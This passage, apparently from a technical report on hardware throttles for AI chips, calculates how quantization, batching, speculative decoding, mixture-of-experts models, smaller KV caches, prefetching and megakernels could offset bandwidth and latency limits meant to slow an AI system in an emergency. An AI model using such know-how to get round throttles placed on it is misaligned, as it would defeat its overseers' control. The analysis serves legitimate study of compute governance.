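2 × 2^(−2R) − 2^(−4R) if both are, for R above 0.906

Below 0.906 bit, the best scheme discards some coordinates and uses its bits for the rest, and the limit for two compressed matrices becomes a straight line. Both limits are proven for any encoding, however complicated. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy also constructed codes that reach them as the matrices grow.

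The table converts the limits to typical errors by taking square roots.

| Bits per entry | One matrix compressed | Both compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% |
| 1 | 50% | 66% |

Removing one bit per number roughly doubles the error, but going from 4 bits to 3 cuts traffic by only a quarter. The same theorem rules out making decode compute-bound for a single conversation by lowering precision alone. On the A100, that would take about 0.08 bits per number (16/200), with an error of at least 95%.

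The theorem doesn't cover how much error a model can tolerate, and real matrices have patterns that a code can exploit. In a language model, activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors in some weights matter more. The best method, waterfilling, uses more bits where errors do the most damage. Lifar and colleagues proved that WaterSIC comes within 0.255 bit of the waterfilling limit when the weights follow a normal distribution and errors are small. GPTQ can be arbitrarily far from that limit in the worst case. But with activation statistics measured in Llama-3-8B and a random rotation, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy found that GPTQ was within about 0.1 bit of WaterSIC. Better rounding of single layers can therefore gain little more at moderate precision.

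The hardware formats are further from the limit. According to an approximate formula in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication I*, an ideal code would need about 3.2 bits per value to match the error of NVFP4, which uses 4.5. That would cut memory traffic by another factor of 1.4, but only if the chip could unpack the code at full speed. NestQuant, a practical method, is about 0.6 bit more accurate than NVFP4 at the same size.

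### Fitted curves and estimates of capacity

Scaling laws for precision try to predict how quantization affects a whole model. They are curves fitted to experiments, so they may not hold outside the range tested. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) modelled training in low precision as a reduction in the model's effective number of parameters. They also found that models trained in lower precision degrade less when quantized further. Ouyang and colleagues, as summarised in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), found that fully trained models degrade more at low precision than undertrained ones.

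Later work revised the curve. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that Kumar and colleagues' formula fitted low-precision floating-point training badly, and proposed one that accounts for the block size and for how a format divides its bits between exponent and mantissa. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* found that the error from 4-bit weights and activations shrinks as models grow and increases with more training data. It tested this on models of up to 973 million parameters, and Kimi K3 is nearly 3,000 times as large.

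*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measured how much information a parameter can hold by training small models on random sequences, which a model can only memorise. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the training precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the added bits were not used for memorisation.

Other set-ups give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter from invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and got about 0.8. Each figure is specific to the models and training methods tested.

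Simple counting proves that a model stored in b bits per parameter can't hold more than b bits of information per parameter. If a model used 3.6 bits per parameter, switching from MXFP4 to a format that cut traffic by more than a factor of 1.2 would lose some of what the model had memorised. If it used 2 bits, the limit would be a factor of 2.1. A user who needs only part of that knowledge could go further, but the model would be less capable.

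## Generating one token at a time under a bandwidth limit

During decode, the chip has to read all the weights the model uses for each token, however few bits each weight takes up. An operator can offset a cut in bandwidth by generating more tokens each time the chip reads the weights or by reducing the amount of data it has to read.

### The decode floor

A decode step can't finish before its data has arrived:

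time per step ≥ (bytes of active weights + bytes of KV cache) / bandwidth

The active weights are the ones the model uses for the current token, which in a dense model means all of them. Reading them from memory is compulsory traffic, so reordering the computation can't reduce it. The A100 can't keep the weights close to its arithmetic units between steps, because its caches, shared memory and registers hold less than 100 MB in total.

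The worked examples in this section are new calculations for Llama-3-70B running on four 80 GB A100s. The model has 141 GB of 16-bit weights and adds 328 KB to the KV cache for each token, according to *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Each chip has a bandwidth of 2,039 GB/s, and together the four have 320 GB of DRAM and 8,156 GB/s of bandwidth. The calculations assume that the chips split the work evenly and lose no time communicating.

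For one conversation of 4,096 tokens, each step reads 142 GB. The read takes 17.5 milliseconds, so the model generates at most 57 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes about 0.12 milliseconds. If a throttle cuts the bandwidth to an eighth, a step takes 140 milliseconds and the model generates 7 tokens a second.

Many programs run well above this floor, particularly on fast chips. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* measured the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B on several GPUs. The program reached 81% of the speed that the floor allows on Nvidia's L4, which has 300 GB/s of bandwidth, but only 27% on the H100, which has 3,350 GB/s. The host processor spent much of the lost time starting many small kernels one after another. Recording the sequence of kernel launches once and replaying it sped up the H100 by a factor of 1.26 but the L4 by only 1.03.

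A program like this loses less of its speed to a throttle than one running at the floor would. By these figures, cutting the H100's bandwidth to an eighth would make each step 2.2 to 2.9 times as long, depending on how much of the overhead overlaps with data movement. Slowing the DRAM's clock to an eighth reduced the speed of the decode kernel that Ma and Forzani simulated by 68%, also less than the floor's 87.5%. A better program would be faster at every bandwidth but would lose a larger fraction of its speed to the throttle.

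### Larger batches

Reading the weights once can serve every conversation in a batch, but each conversation adds its own KV cache to the memory traffic. The table gives the floor, in tokens per second, for conversations of 4,096 tokens.

| Conversations | Data read per step | Full bandwidth: each | Full bandwidth: total | One-eighth: each | One-eighth: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 GB | 57 | 57 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
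| 32 | 184 GB | 44 | 1,420 | 5.5 | 177 |
| 133 | 320 GB | 26 | 3,390 | 3.2 | 424 |

On the throttled chips, nine conversations together produce as many tokens as one did before the cut, but each runs at less than 7 tokens a second. The combined output is enough for an AI system that can divide its work among parallel copies of itself, but it doesn't help with a single long chain of reasoning, because each token depends on the ones before it.

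The batch stops growing at 133 conversations because the weights and caches then fill all 320 GB. At 131,072 tokens each, only four conversations would fit. Once the memory is full, every step reads all of it, so each conversation's speed in tokens a second is bandwidth divided by capacity, whatever the model or the length of the text. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) models chips with 4,000 GB/s of bandwidth and 96 GB of memory each, which gives 42 tokens a second by this rule. The paper's model gives 43 for Llama-3-70B on eight such chips, with both 4,000-token and 128,000-token contexts. Total output across all conversations falls from 48,000 tokens a second with the shorter contexts to 1,500 with the longer ones, because far fewer long conversations fit.

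Most of this gain comes from batch capacity that the operator wasn't using before the throttle. Decode is memory-bound at every batch size in the table, so the throttle removes seven-eighths of the output in every row. An operator who already fills the memory can't increase the batch size to compensate.

Short conversations allow some true offset. A batch of 256 conversations of 512 tokens each is compute-bound on the full chips and produces about 8,800 tokens a second, so a larger batch would not raise throughput. Under the throttle, the same batch produces 1,400 tokens a second. Filling the memory with 1,066 conversations raises this to 3,400, a recovered share of 0.27, though each conversation then runs at only 3 tokens a second.

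### Speculative decoding

The floor applies to each reading of the weights, and a single reading can yield several tokens even for one conversation. Speculative decoding does this by guessing ahead:

1. A draft model, much smaller than the target model, writes k tokens one at a time.
2. The target model processes all k tokens in parallel, as it would a prompt, and works out what it would have written at each position.
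3. The program keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that the target model rejects.
4. It then adds one token from the target model's own calculation, so every pass yields at least one.

In theory, speculative decoding produces output with the same probabilities as ordinary decoding, so it changes the algorithm without changing the function being computed. Liu and colleagues did see small differences in practice, which they attribute to rounding and the order of parallel operations.

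Suppose the target model accepts each drafted token with probability α, provided it has accepted all the earlier ones. The expected number of accepted tokens is

α + α² + … + α^k

With the target model's own token, each pass yields (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α) tokens on average. If a pass of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of a target pass,

speedup = (1 − α^(k+1)) / ((1 − α)(kc + 1))

This assumes that checking k tokens takes no longer than writing one, which is roughly true while decode is memory-bound. Liu and colleagues measured a c of about 0.125 for a 1-billion-parameter draft model and a 70-billion-parameter target, and the table uses that value.

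| Drafted tokens, k | Tokens per pass, α = 0.8 | Speedup, α = 0.8 | Speedup, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 2.15 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 3.69 | 2.27 | 1.47 |
| 8 | 4.33 | 2.16 | 1.24 |
| 16 | 4.89 | 1.63 | 0.83 |

A pass can yield at most 1/(1 − α) tokens on average, or five when α is 0.8, however long the draft is. In practice, longer drafts stop helping sooner because later tokens are harder to guess. In *A Sparse Glimpse of the Whole* (2026), drafting 16 tokens at a time cut one method's acceptance rate to 6.3% and slowed it to 0.36 times the speed of ordinary decoding.

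Liu and colleagues tested several methods in the serving program vLLM. One of them, EAGLE, drafts with a small extra layer attached to the target model. On four H100s, it ran Llama-3-70B 1.96 times as fast as ordinary decoding for one conversation and 1.72 times as fast for a batch of 32. Another method drafts by copying phrases from earlier in the text. It needs no training and works best for editing code, where much of the output repeats the input. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average speedup of almost fivefold across tests that included a 70-billion-parameter model, but it uses additional GPUs for drafting.

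For a single conversation, these speedups are mostly reserve, since they are available on the full chips too. But speculative decoding should gain more under a throttle. The 1-billion-parameter draft model has less than 2% as many weights as its target, so its c of 0.125 is probably mostly overhead that doesn't depend on bandwidth. A throttle would therefore slow the target much more than the draft, which would lower c. If c fell to 0.03, five-token drafts with an α of 0.8 would give a speedup of 3.2 instead of 2.3. The throttled chips would then run at about 18% of the full chips' speed instead of 12.5%.

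Large batches also leave more to gain. *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* (2026) notes that speculative decoding is hardest to justify at large batch sizes, where the target model is already compute-bound and each drafted token uses scarce compute. Drafting several alternative continuations at once makes it even harder to justify. Liu and colleagues found that checking 21 drafted tokens arranged in a branching tree was slower than ordinary decoding by the time the batch size reached 64.

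A bandwidth throttle leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. For the batch of 133 conversations above, checking three drafted tokens per conversation takes 65 milliseconds of arithmetic, while reading the memory takes 39 milliseconds on the full chips and 314 on the throttled ones. With an α of 0.8, ignoring the time spent drafting, speculative decoding multiplies output by 1.8 on the full chips and 2.95 on the throttled ones. The throttled chips then run at 21% of the full chips' speed when both use speculative decoding, compared with 12.5% when neither does.

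### Reading fewer experts

An operator who already runs a mixture-of-experts model can also reduce how many experts it reads. A single token uses only a few experts, but a batch has to read every expert that any of its tokens uses. If each token picked e of the E experts at random, a batch of b tokens would read, on average, this share of them:

1 − (1 − e/E)^b

When each token uses 8 of 256 experts, one token uses 3% of the experts, a batch of 32 uses 64% and a batch of 64 uses 87%. *XShare* (2026) reports similar figures of 62% for 32 tokens and 95% for 64. Going from one token to 32 therefore multiplies expert traffic by about 20, so batching saves much less than in a dense model.

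*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) finds that at moderate batch sizes, the time an expert layer takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of different experts it reads. Its method reroutes tokens so that the batch uses fewer experts, without retraining the model. *Channel Selection for Mixture-of-Experts Decoding Needs No Calibration Data* (2026) reads only part of each expert, choosing the channels that matter most for the current token. This raised the speed of a single stream from 155–171 tokens a second to 196–217. The gain shrinks in larger batches, because together the tokens need more of the channels. Both methods change the function the model computes, so they may reduce accuracy.

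Speculative decoding reduces these savings because the drafted tokens use additional experts. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) compared the measured time to check drafts with a prediction based only on the bytes of weights read. Checking took less time than predicted for every model tested, and the gap was largest for Qwen3-235B, which has many small experts. Running time therefore depended on more than the number of bytes read. Under a deep bandwidth throttle, the bytes read would determine more of the running time, and some of this advantage would probably disappear.

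### Changes that need retraining

A model's structure determines how much data it has to read, and changing that structure usually requires retraining. An operator can't retrain a model the day a throttle takes effect, but may be able to download one that someone else has trained.

#### A smaller KV cache

In the original form of attention, each query head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention shares them among several heads. Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, which makes its cache an eighth of the size. Each query head still does the same arithmetic, so arithmetic intensity rises in proportion to the size of the group, as *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) points out.

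Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer and derives the keys and values of all heads from it. In DeepSeek-V3 the list has 512 numbers, with another 64 that encode the token's position. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that the combined list is 57 times smaller than separate keys and values for all 128 heads.

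This saving requires more arithmetic. The program never expands the stored list into separate keys and values, so each head works with vectors of more than 500 numbers instead of 128. Compared with grouped-query attention that has 128 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, latent attention reads 3.56 times fewer numbers but does 4.25 times as much arithmetic, according to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026).

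With 16-bit numbers, latent attention does 242 operations per byte, compared with 16 for grouped-query attention. The ridge point of the 80 GB A100 is about 153 operations per byte, so latent attention is compute-bound on the full chip and only 2.3 times as fast as grouped-query attention. After an eightfold bandwidth cut, it is memory-bound and 3.6 times as fast, so part of the gain is a true offset.

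Other designs reduce the number of layers that keep a growing cache, or the number of cache entries read for each token. In Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers have a cache that grows with the text, according to *Minima-KV* (2026). The others summarise the earlier text in a fixed amount of memory.

DeepSeek's recent models use sparse attention. DeepSeek-V4 merges groups of neighbouring cache entries into one, according to DeepSeek-AI's technical report (2026). A small scoring step, the indexer, then picks the entries that seem most relevant to the current token, and the attention step reads only those and the most recent tokens. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shrinks the cache further by sharing one cache among several layers and storing it in 4 bits.

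The table compares the sizes of these caches. The figures for Llama-2-13B and DeepSeek-V2 come from *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026).

| Model | How it limits the cache | Bytes per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | not at all | 820,000 | 107 GB |
| Llama-3-70B | grouped-query attention | 328,000 | 43 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | latent attention | 69,120 | 9.1 GB |
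| Qwen3.6-27B | cache in a quarter of its layers | 65,536 | 8.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | merged entries, shared layers, 4 bits | 890 | 0.12 GB |

Some of these models also keep a fixed amount of memory per conversation, which the table leaves out.

A smaller cache does little to speed up a single conversation with a large dense model. Even with 131,072 tokens, Llama-3-70B's cache is less than a quarter of the data the model reads, so eliminating the cache would make decoding only 1.3 times faster. The benefit is larger for batches because more conversations fit in memory. If the cache were 3.56 times smaller, the four throttled A100s could hold about 470 conversations of 4,096 tokens instead of 133, and would produce about 1,500 tokens a second instead of 424.

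#### Fewer active weights

Moving from a dense model to a mixture of experts reduces weight reads, which are the larger part of the memory traffic. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses only 16 billion per token in decode. At the same precision, it reads 4.4 times fewer bytes of weights per token than Llama-3-70B. On the throttled chips, this would raise the limit for a single stream from 7 to about 32 tokens a second.

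However, the chips must still store all the experts. The 552 billion parameters would take up 1.1 TB at 16 bits and 293 GB even at 4.25 bits, which is nearly all the memory of the four A100s. Mixture-of-experts models therefore offset a bandwidth throttle well but a DRAM capacity throttle poorly.

Mixture-of-experts models also need very large batches to use the chip's arithmetic fully. With 8 of 256 experts per token, each expert processes one token in 32 on average. To give every expert enough tokens to reach the ridge, the 80 GB A100 would need a batch of about 4,900 tokens, or 39,000 after an eightfold bandwidth cut.

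### Replacing the model

An operator who can't speed up a model enough can switch to a smaller one. This works immediately and under any throttle, but the smaller model is usually less capable. Newer small models often match older large ones, so the operator can express the lost capability as months of AI progress.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 75-fold a year for newly reached scores, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

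If cost falls r-fold a year, and a throttle makes each token c times as expensive to produce, progress makes up the difference in

12 × log c / log r months

| Bandwidth left | Newly reached score (75-fold a year) | Average (13-fold) | Two years later (4.7-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| One-quarter | 4 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| One-eighth | 6 months | 10 months | 16 months |

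So an eightfold bandwidth cut cancels out roughly 6 to 16 months of progress. An operator can switch to a model that needs an eighth as much bandwidth and lose about that many months of capability, or wait that long and can expect a new model to deliver the old capability at the old speed.

These figures are rough because they measure price, while a bandwidth throttle limits bytes. Prices also fall when companies accept lower profits or buy more efficient chips, and neither helps someone with a throttled chip. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, which would exaggerate the early decline. The rate also varies between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for the mathematics benchmark MATH 500 and 3.23-fold for another, AIME 2024. At the slower rate, an eightfold cut would be equivalent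 to 21 months of price declines.

DeepSeek's models allow a more direct comparison because the company publishes how many parameters each one uses. It reports that the base version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about the same knowledge, reasoning and coding ability as the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose technical report appeared about three months earlier. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters per token in decode, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro, which is about a threefold reduction. Two reductions of that size would more than make up for an eightfold cut in bandwidth. However, the company is evaluating its own models, and V4.1-Flash still lags much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

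After the eightfold cut, the four A100s have a combined memory bandwidth of 1,020 GB/s, about the same as a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on one consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less. The throttled A100s should do somewhat better, since they have far more memory and computing power than a gaming card.

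Progress doesn't help throttled chips catch up with others, because unthrottled chips can run the new models too and remain eight times as fast wherever bandwidth is the limit. A throttle that stays in place therefore acts more like a delay of several months than a permanent ceiling on capability. If an AI system has to be slowed during an emergency lasting hours or days, only existing models matter, and switching to one means accepting the loss in capability.

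## Added latency and how far it can be hidden

A program can keep its full speed under a latency throttle if it requests data early enough. This requires a way to determine in advance which data it will need, and room to store the data that arrives. The A100 estimates below are new calculations.

### Little's law

Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, gives the amount of data that must be on its way at any moment. In a steady flow, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there. *Three Other Models of Computer System Performance* (2019) applies it to an office that receives 200 travel claims a day and has 10,000 pending, so an average claim takes 50 days. For memory, the law becomes

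data in flight = bandwidth × latency

For the whole A100's DRAM at normal latency, this gives the 620 KB mentioned earlier.

In *DGNA*, Liu, Chen and Carlson (2026) measured a latency of 218 cycles for the near half of the A100's L2 cache and 379 for the far half, an average of about 300. Multiplying that average by eight adds 2,100 cycles to every L2 access. A DRAM access normally takes about 566 cycles and passes through the L2, so it has the same added delay.

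The table applies the law to one SM. The DRAM row gives each SM an equal share of 1,555 GB/s. The other two rates come from *Inside the NVIDIA Ampere Architecture* (Krashinsky and Giroux, 2020). *Inside the NVIDIA Ampere Architecture* calculates that a 128 by 128 tile needs 32 bytes per cycle at peak arithmetic, and gives the L2's total bandwidth as 80 slices of 64 bytes per cycle each.

| Data flowing into one SM | Bytes per cycle | In flight, normal latency | In flight, L2 latency × 8 |
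|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM at full bandwidth (decode) | 10 | 5.8 KB | 27 KB |
| 128 by 128 tile at peak arithmetic (prefill) | 32 | 9.6 KB | 77 KB |
| L2 at full bandwidth | 47 | 14 KB | 114 KB |

In every case, the data fits in an SM's 164 KB of shared memory. The SM also has to track every outstanding request, and it is unclear how many an A100 can handle. Newer chips can evidently handle a lot. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) calculates that a chip with 8 TB/s of bandwidth and a latency of about 700 nanoseconds needs 37 KB in flight per SM, which is more than a throttled A100 would need for decode.

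### How kernels keep data in flight

The simplest way to hide a delay is to run many threads. An SM can switch to a different warp on every cycle, so some warps compute while others wait for memory. According to AMD's *Understanding GPU performance*, this switching can hide the latency completely if enough warps have independent work.

On the A100, about 45 warps per SM could keep the DRAM busy at normal latency if each thread waited for one 4-byte number. At eight times the normal L2 latency, this would take about 210 warps, but an SM can hold only 64. Loading 16 bytes per thread would reduce the number needed to 53. However, a matrix multiplication kernel can't run that many warps because its running sums take up too many registers.

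Each thread can also issue several loads before it uses any of the data, but this doesn't always help. Manjunath and Ramachandra M (2026), in *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100*, found that bandwidth peaked at about 3,050 GB/s with two loads per thread and fell by 35% with eight. Bandwidth still fell when they held the total work constant, and they did not identify the cause.

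Asynchronous copies avoid some of these problems by moving data into shared memory in the background, without passing it through registers. In the same H100 tests, a kernel with 16 groups of copies outstanding got 2.1 to 2.9 times the bandwidth of a matching kernel that used plain loads. With only one group outstanding, the two were about equal.

Colfax Research describes two ways that matrix multiplication kernels use these copies to prefetch. In a multistage kernel, every warp starts copying later tiles before it computes on the current one. In a warp-specialized kernel, some warps only move data and others only compute.

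The number of buffers determines how long a delay the kernel can cover. With the usual 128 by 128 tile, each step of the multiplication uses 16 KB of data and takes 512 cycles of arithmetic. Covering a delay of 2,400 cycles therefore requires five steps' data in flight, plus one step's data in use. These six buffers take up 96 KB of shared memory, well within the limit, so prefill should lose almost nothing. In the Princeton simulations, it lost 3%.

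### Why decode slowed down

By the same calculation, decode should also be able to hide the added latency. In the simulated case with 128 tokens, the weights arrive from DRAM more slowly than the arithmetic units can use them, so a step takes at least 830 cycles. A kernel with two buffers can hide the normal DRAM latency of 566 cycles. If the latency rises to about 2,670 cycles, the same kernel falls to 31% of its speed, but five buffers, or 80 KB, would restore full speed. The recovered share would be 1. This would be a true offset, because the three extra buffers would not make the kernel faster on the full chip.

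The simulated decode kernel lost 80% of its speed, which is more than a shortage of buffers can easily explain. Reading the weights at full DRAM bandwidth takes about 95,000 cycles, so a fivefold slowdown adds at least 380,000 cycles, or about 180 consecutive delays of 2,100 cycles. But each SM runs only about 114 steps, so even a kernel that fetched one step's data at a time would add only about 114 delays.

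Ma and Forzani report that the decode kernel issued instructions at similar rates after the throttle took effect. The lost cycles came at the end, in a long tail with only a few instructions remaining.

One possible cause is the way Stream-K finishes a tile. Each tile has 128 steps and each SM does about 114, so two or three SMs must share every tile and then combine their partial sums through the L2. With four warps, each thread holds 128 running sums. If each thread read its partner's sums one at a time, it would wait through 128 delays per set. The study doesn't report how the kernel reads these sums, so this is a guess.

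If the guess is right, dividing the work differently would help more than deepening the buffers in the main loop. A conventional kernel, which gives each SM whole tiles, would not need to combine partial sums and would expose only a few delays, at the start and end of the run. In theory, this would recover nearly all of the loss.

L2 latency affects decode attention much less, which suggests that the loss comes from the kernel and not from decode itself. Attention reads many separate KV caches, so it can probably have many memory requests outstanding at once.

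Part of the recovered speed would still come from spare capacity, because the simulated kernel left most of the DRAM bandwidth unused even on the unthrottled chip.

### Pure delays and limits on throughput

Prefetching works only against a pure delay, where many requests can wait at the same time. If the throttle holds one request at a time while the others queue, it also limits throughput, and issuing more requests only makes the queue longer.

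The circuit that Ma and Forzani describe seems to be the queueing kind. It gives each of the L2's 40 banks a buffer register that holds one request and a counter that tracks how long to hold it. At the maximum delay of 1,600 cycles, with 128 bytes per request, the 40 banks together could deliver only about 4.5 GB/s. Reading the decode kernel's weights would take more than 300 times as long as it does at full DRAM bandwidth, and prefill would slow down about a thousandfold.

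The simulated losses of 80% and 3% are far too small for that, so the simulator must have let requests overlap. Congestion between the SMs and the L2 also suggests overlap, because it fell as latency rose, whereas a buffer that held one request at a time would have increased it. The simulated results therefore show the effect of a pure delay, and the circuit as described would come close to switching the chip off.

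A pure delay would need roughly a thousand times the 10,680 bits of storage in the proposed design. In prefill at peak speed, the L2 receives about 27 requests per cycle, so by Little's law a delay of 1,600 cycles leaves about 43,000 requests waiting. At the study's 256 bits per request, storing them would take 1.4 MB. This is under 4% of the L2's capacity, so a chip designer could probably include it.

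A designer could also choose an intermediate circuit, with room for only some of the waiting requests. It would act as a latency throttle on programs that make few requests and as a bandwidth throttle on programs that make many. Prefetching would help only up to the throughput limit. Beyond that point, a program would have to reduce its traffic, for example with larger tiles or fewer bits per number.

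### The dependency chain

Buffering doesn't help when a program can't get the address of its next read until the current read finishes. A program made up of such reads slows down in exact proportion to the latency, which is why researchers use such programs to measure it. *Demystifying the Nvidia Ampere Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Instruction-level Analysis* (2022) uses a pointer-chasing test, in which each array element depends on the one before, so the reads happen one at a time.

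A language model has a milder version of this problem. Its weights sit at known addresses, so a kernel can fetch them long before it needs them. But it can't compute a layer's results before it has the previous layer's, and the SMs have to pass those results to one another through the L2. This gives a lower limit:

time per token ≥ number of dependent memory steps × latency

In an ordinary transformer layer, the SMs must exchange results about five times:

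- before computing the queries, keys and values
- before attention
- before the multiplication that follows attention
- before the first feed-forward multiplication
- before the second feed-forward multiplication

Each exchange takes roughly three L2 accesses in a row. One SM writes its result and signals that it is ready, then another SM checks the signal and reads the result. With five exchanges per layer, an 80-layer model has about 80 × 5 × 3 = 1,200 dependent accesses per token.

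| L2 latency | Minimum time per token | Maximum speed of one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (300 cycles) | 0.26 ms | 3,900 tokens/s |
| Eightfold (2,400 cycles) | 2.0 ms | 490 tokens/s |

The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and it leaves out communication between chips.

This limit hardly matters for a large dense model. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, and memory bandwidth on four A100s means each token takes at least 17.5 milliseconds. Even if the chips fetched no weights during the exchanges, the latency throttle would make each token take only about 10% longer.

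The limit matters more for models that read less data. A mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion active parameters, stored at 4.25 bits each, reads 8.5 GB per token, which takes the four A100s about 1 millisecond. If the model had 80 layers, the throttled exchanges would take twice as long as the reading and would halve the model's speed, no matter how good the prefetching is. Quantization and sparse models offset a bandwidth throttle well, but they don't shorten the dependency chain.

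Splitting each layer across more chips has the same effect. With the throttle on, one layer's exchanges take about 26 microseconds. An 80 GB A100 can read 52 MB in that time. Once Llama-3-70B is spread over more than about 34 of these chips, each chip reads less than 52 MB per layer, and latency becomes the limit. The number of layers doesn't change this threshold, because exchange time and reading time both grow in proportion to it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Hardware* includes a similar exercise on kernel launch time.

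Some newer designs also lengthen the chain of dependent steps. A mixture-of-experts layer can't fetch its experts until it has chosen them, and sparse attention can't fetch cache entries until it has scored them. Each choice adds a DRAM access to the chain, and that access takes about 1.9 microseconds under the throttle. With one such access in each of 80 layers, this adds 0.15 milliseconds per token.

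### Merging kernels

Most programs are slower than the dependency chain requires, because they run each operation as a separate kernel. *ForgeMegakernel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that serving programs on an H100 launch 280 to 448 kernels per token. The memory system must finish with one kernel before the next can make progress. Replaying a recorded sequence of launches removes the host processor's delays but not these boundaries between kernels, as *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) points out.

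A latency throttle adds delay at every boundary. If the memory sits idle for one full DRAM latency at each of 448 boundaries, an A100 loses about 0.2 milliseconds per token normally and 0.85 milliseconds under the throttle.

A megakernel avoids this by running the whole decode step as one kernel. In the *ForgeMegakernel* design, each SM has its own list of instructions. Counters record when each result is ready, so an SM waits only for the results it needs, not for every other SM. A shared pool of buffers lets an SM load data for its next instruction while it finishes the current one. Separate kernels took 1.06 to 1.45 times as long as a single kernel that moved the same number of bytes. That saving is available without a throttle, so it counts as reserve. Any extra gain under a latency throttle would be a true offset.

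Separate kernels can also get this benefit, because newer Nvidia chips let a kernel start and load its data before the previous one has finished. *Understanding GPU Megakernels* (2026) used this feature to rebuild two megakernel systems as separate kernels on an H100. One took 5.7% less time per decode step than the megakernel it replaced, and the other was about as fast. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from loading data early.

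### Shortening the chain

Once a program loads everything it can in advance, only a shorter chain can reduce the minimum time per token. A developer could train a model with 40 layers instead of 80, with each layer about 1.4 times as wide to keep the number of weights roughly the same. This would cut the minimum time under the throttle from 2.0 to 1.0 milliseconds per token. Running attention and the feed-forward step in parallel would cut the exchanges per layer from five to three. Both changes require training a new model, which may be less accurate.

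Speculative decoding needs no change to the main model. Suppose a 16-layer draft model writes three tokens before each pass of the main model, and each pass yields 2.95 tokens on average. The chain then covers 80 layers of the main model and 48 of the draft model, or about 43 layers per token. This lowers the minimum time per token under the throttle to 1.1 milliseconds. A one-layer draft model, similar to EAGLE's, would lower it to about 0.7 milliseconds if its guesses were equally good. The draft model's depth therefore matters more under a latency throttle than under a bandwidth throttle, where its size matters most.

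An operator who cares about total output can run more conversations at once. The conversations go through the chain together, so the throttle limits the speed of each one but not how many the chip can serve.

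## What kernel rewriting has gained in practice

The lower bounds describe what a nearly perfect program could do on a throttled chip. Real kernels fall short of that, and past rewrites give some idea of how large the gap is and how long it takes to write a better kernel. Rewriting has made naive code hundreds of times as fast, but it has usually gained 10% or less on attention kernels that experts had already tuned for the same chip.

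### Two decades of tightening memory

For decades, chip designers have improved memory more slowly than arithmetic, though not on purpose. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) compares the hardware used for AI over about 20 years. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from its totals.

| | Growth over 20 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 60,000-fold | 73% |
| DRAM bandwidth | 100-fold | 26% |
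| Bandwidth between chips | 30-fold | 19% |

The arithmetic available per byte of DRAM bandwidth therefore rose 600-fold, or about 38% a year. At that rate it grows eightfold in six and a half years. Programmers have already coped with changes as large as the deepest throttle in the Princeton simulations, but they had years to adapt, and faster chips made up for much of the imbalance.

DRAM is still improving. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that HBM4, the next generation, doubles the width of the connection to 2,048 bits. The paper still predicts that future gains will come more from moving less data than from adding arithmetic capacity.

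Memory bandwidth has fallen further behind arithmetic inside the SM. Nvidia doubled each SM's matrix throughput with the H100 and doubled it again with the B200, the main chip of its Blackwell generation. But each SM's shared memory still delivers 128 bytes per cycle (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026, *FlashAttention-4*). To keep the arithmetic units busy, a kernel must therefore do 64 operations per byte from shared memory on the B200, up from 32 on the H100 and 16 on the A100.

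### FlashAttention on three generations of chips

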